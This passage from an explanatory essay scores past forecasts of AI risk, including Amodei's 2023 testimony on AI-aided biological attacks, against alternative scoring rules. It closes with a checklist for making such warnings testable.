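| OpenAI raises its rating of persuasion risk to high | 40% likely | Category removed |
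| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly good, except for the hacking test mentioned above. Forecasts of the three risk ratings that could be scored had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Many forecasters correctly doubted that models would devise new kinds of threat. They also doubted that models would help people with little training make known ones, but OpenAI's ratings contradicted this second doubt. That result is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI first applied the high rating as a precaution.

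Forecasters who were right about capability were off by nearly half on revenue and overestimated public concern threefold, differences that a single grade for "predicting AI in 2025" would hide. The persuasion question also failed because OpenAI dropped the category in April, so a forecast should not depend on a scale that the company being assessed can change.

None of the survey's questions measured harm. OpenAI's ratings concern what its models could do, and revenue measures how much people pay for them. Scoring harm would require questions about, for example, the money lost to AI-aided break-ins.

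### A scorecard for the 2023 testimony

Amodei's written testimony contains several claims, and the verdict on most of them depends on the rule.

| Claim in the written testimony | Scoring rule | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In two to three years, AI may be able to supply all the missing pieces | A model matches a top team of virologists on a written test | Right, three months before the period began |
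| Same | Anthropic finds that a model has likely crossed its threshold for known weapons | Right, in April 2026 |
| Same | Novices with AI do much better in the laboratory | Not by summer 2025, and untested for 2026 models |
| This holds if nobody puts appropriate guardrails in place | The condition concerns what the public can get from AI | No score, since leading companies added guardrails |
| Same | The condition concerns what the models can do with safeguards off | Condition makes little difference, so score the capability |
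| This "could" greatly widen the range of people able to attack | Take "could" literally | Almost impossible to get wrong |
| Same | Read "could" as "will" | Not shown so far |
| Many useful mitigations will probably be straightforward to implement | Companies adopt them within three years | Mostly right for biology |
| A mass attack | Score only what he predicted | No score, since he did not forecast one |

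The line about mitigations was also a forecast, though it has received little attention. Companies added refusals and filters within two years but found it harder to keep them working. Anthropic's classifier, for example, had an eleven-month gap.

The choice of test matters more than anything else in the table. If "substantial risk" meant 70%, Amodei gets a good Brier score by the written test. He would get a poor one by the laboratory test if researchers repeated the trial with the models available in July 2026 and the novices still failed. Anyone who strictly applies the condition about guardrails can't mark him right or wrong.

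The spoken version, which Fox News quoted, is scored differently. It had no condition, so the fact that companies added guardrails is no reason to set the forecast aside. It also predicted a wider range of attackers, so a good score on a written test is not enough to confirm it. He risked his reputation more when he spoke than when he wrote, probably without intending to.

The fairest rule for scoring the written text is to test models with their safeguards off, as Anthropic's own study did. By that rule, he was largely right that AI would supply specialized knowledge, but his claim about "all the missing pieces" remains unproven. A critic can fairly discount this rule because it was chosen three years late.

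### What a scorable warning states

A speaker can prevent most of these arguments by settling a few things in advance. The examples below describe one imaginary warning about biology, with invented probabilities.

1. The capability, and a test for it. For example, a model has the capability if, with its safeguards off, it produces the 10-point gain in Righetti's proposed trial, with a harmless virus in place of influenza.
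2. A probability for each of several dates, such as 20% by the end of 2027 and 45% by the end of 2028.
3. Any condition, in a form outsiders can check, and a rule for when it is partly met. Safeguards might count as in place if the ten most capable models, including open-weight ones, refuse 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. If only some of them do, the scorer uses a forecast the speaker gave for that case.
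4. The harm, with its size, period and probability on each branch. An AI-assisted attack that kills more than 100,000 people might have a yearly chance of 0.4% with safeguards and 1.2% without.
5. The people and steps the risk depends on. If lone attackers with a science degree account for two-thirds of the added risk, a trial with such people is a fair test of most of the warning.
6. A result that would lower the estimate, and by how much. If the trial finds a gain of less than three points, for example, the speaker will halve the added risk.
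7. Who will keep score. This should be someone who neither gave the warning nor sells the models, and who will use the original version of each test.

Scorers can borrow a method from insurance to estimate the harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a scenario that a US government program gave to insurers, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. The scenario specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and insurers must estimate their losses. The paper proposes that teams write equally detailed scenarios for AI, and that separate groups of underwriters estimate the probability and cost. This separation is a good safeguard against exaggeration, since people who imagine a disaster may become attached to it. But every added detail makes a scenario less likely to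 come true exactly as written. A scorer should therefore use the detailed version to estimate losses and a broader one, such as any radioactive bomb in a US city, to score the forecast.

Amodei's testimony omitted most of these items, which would have added about a page to a six-page statement. A witness with five minutes to speak can't read them all aloud but has time for a number, a date and the condition, the parts that reporters in 2023 most often left out.
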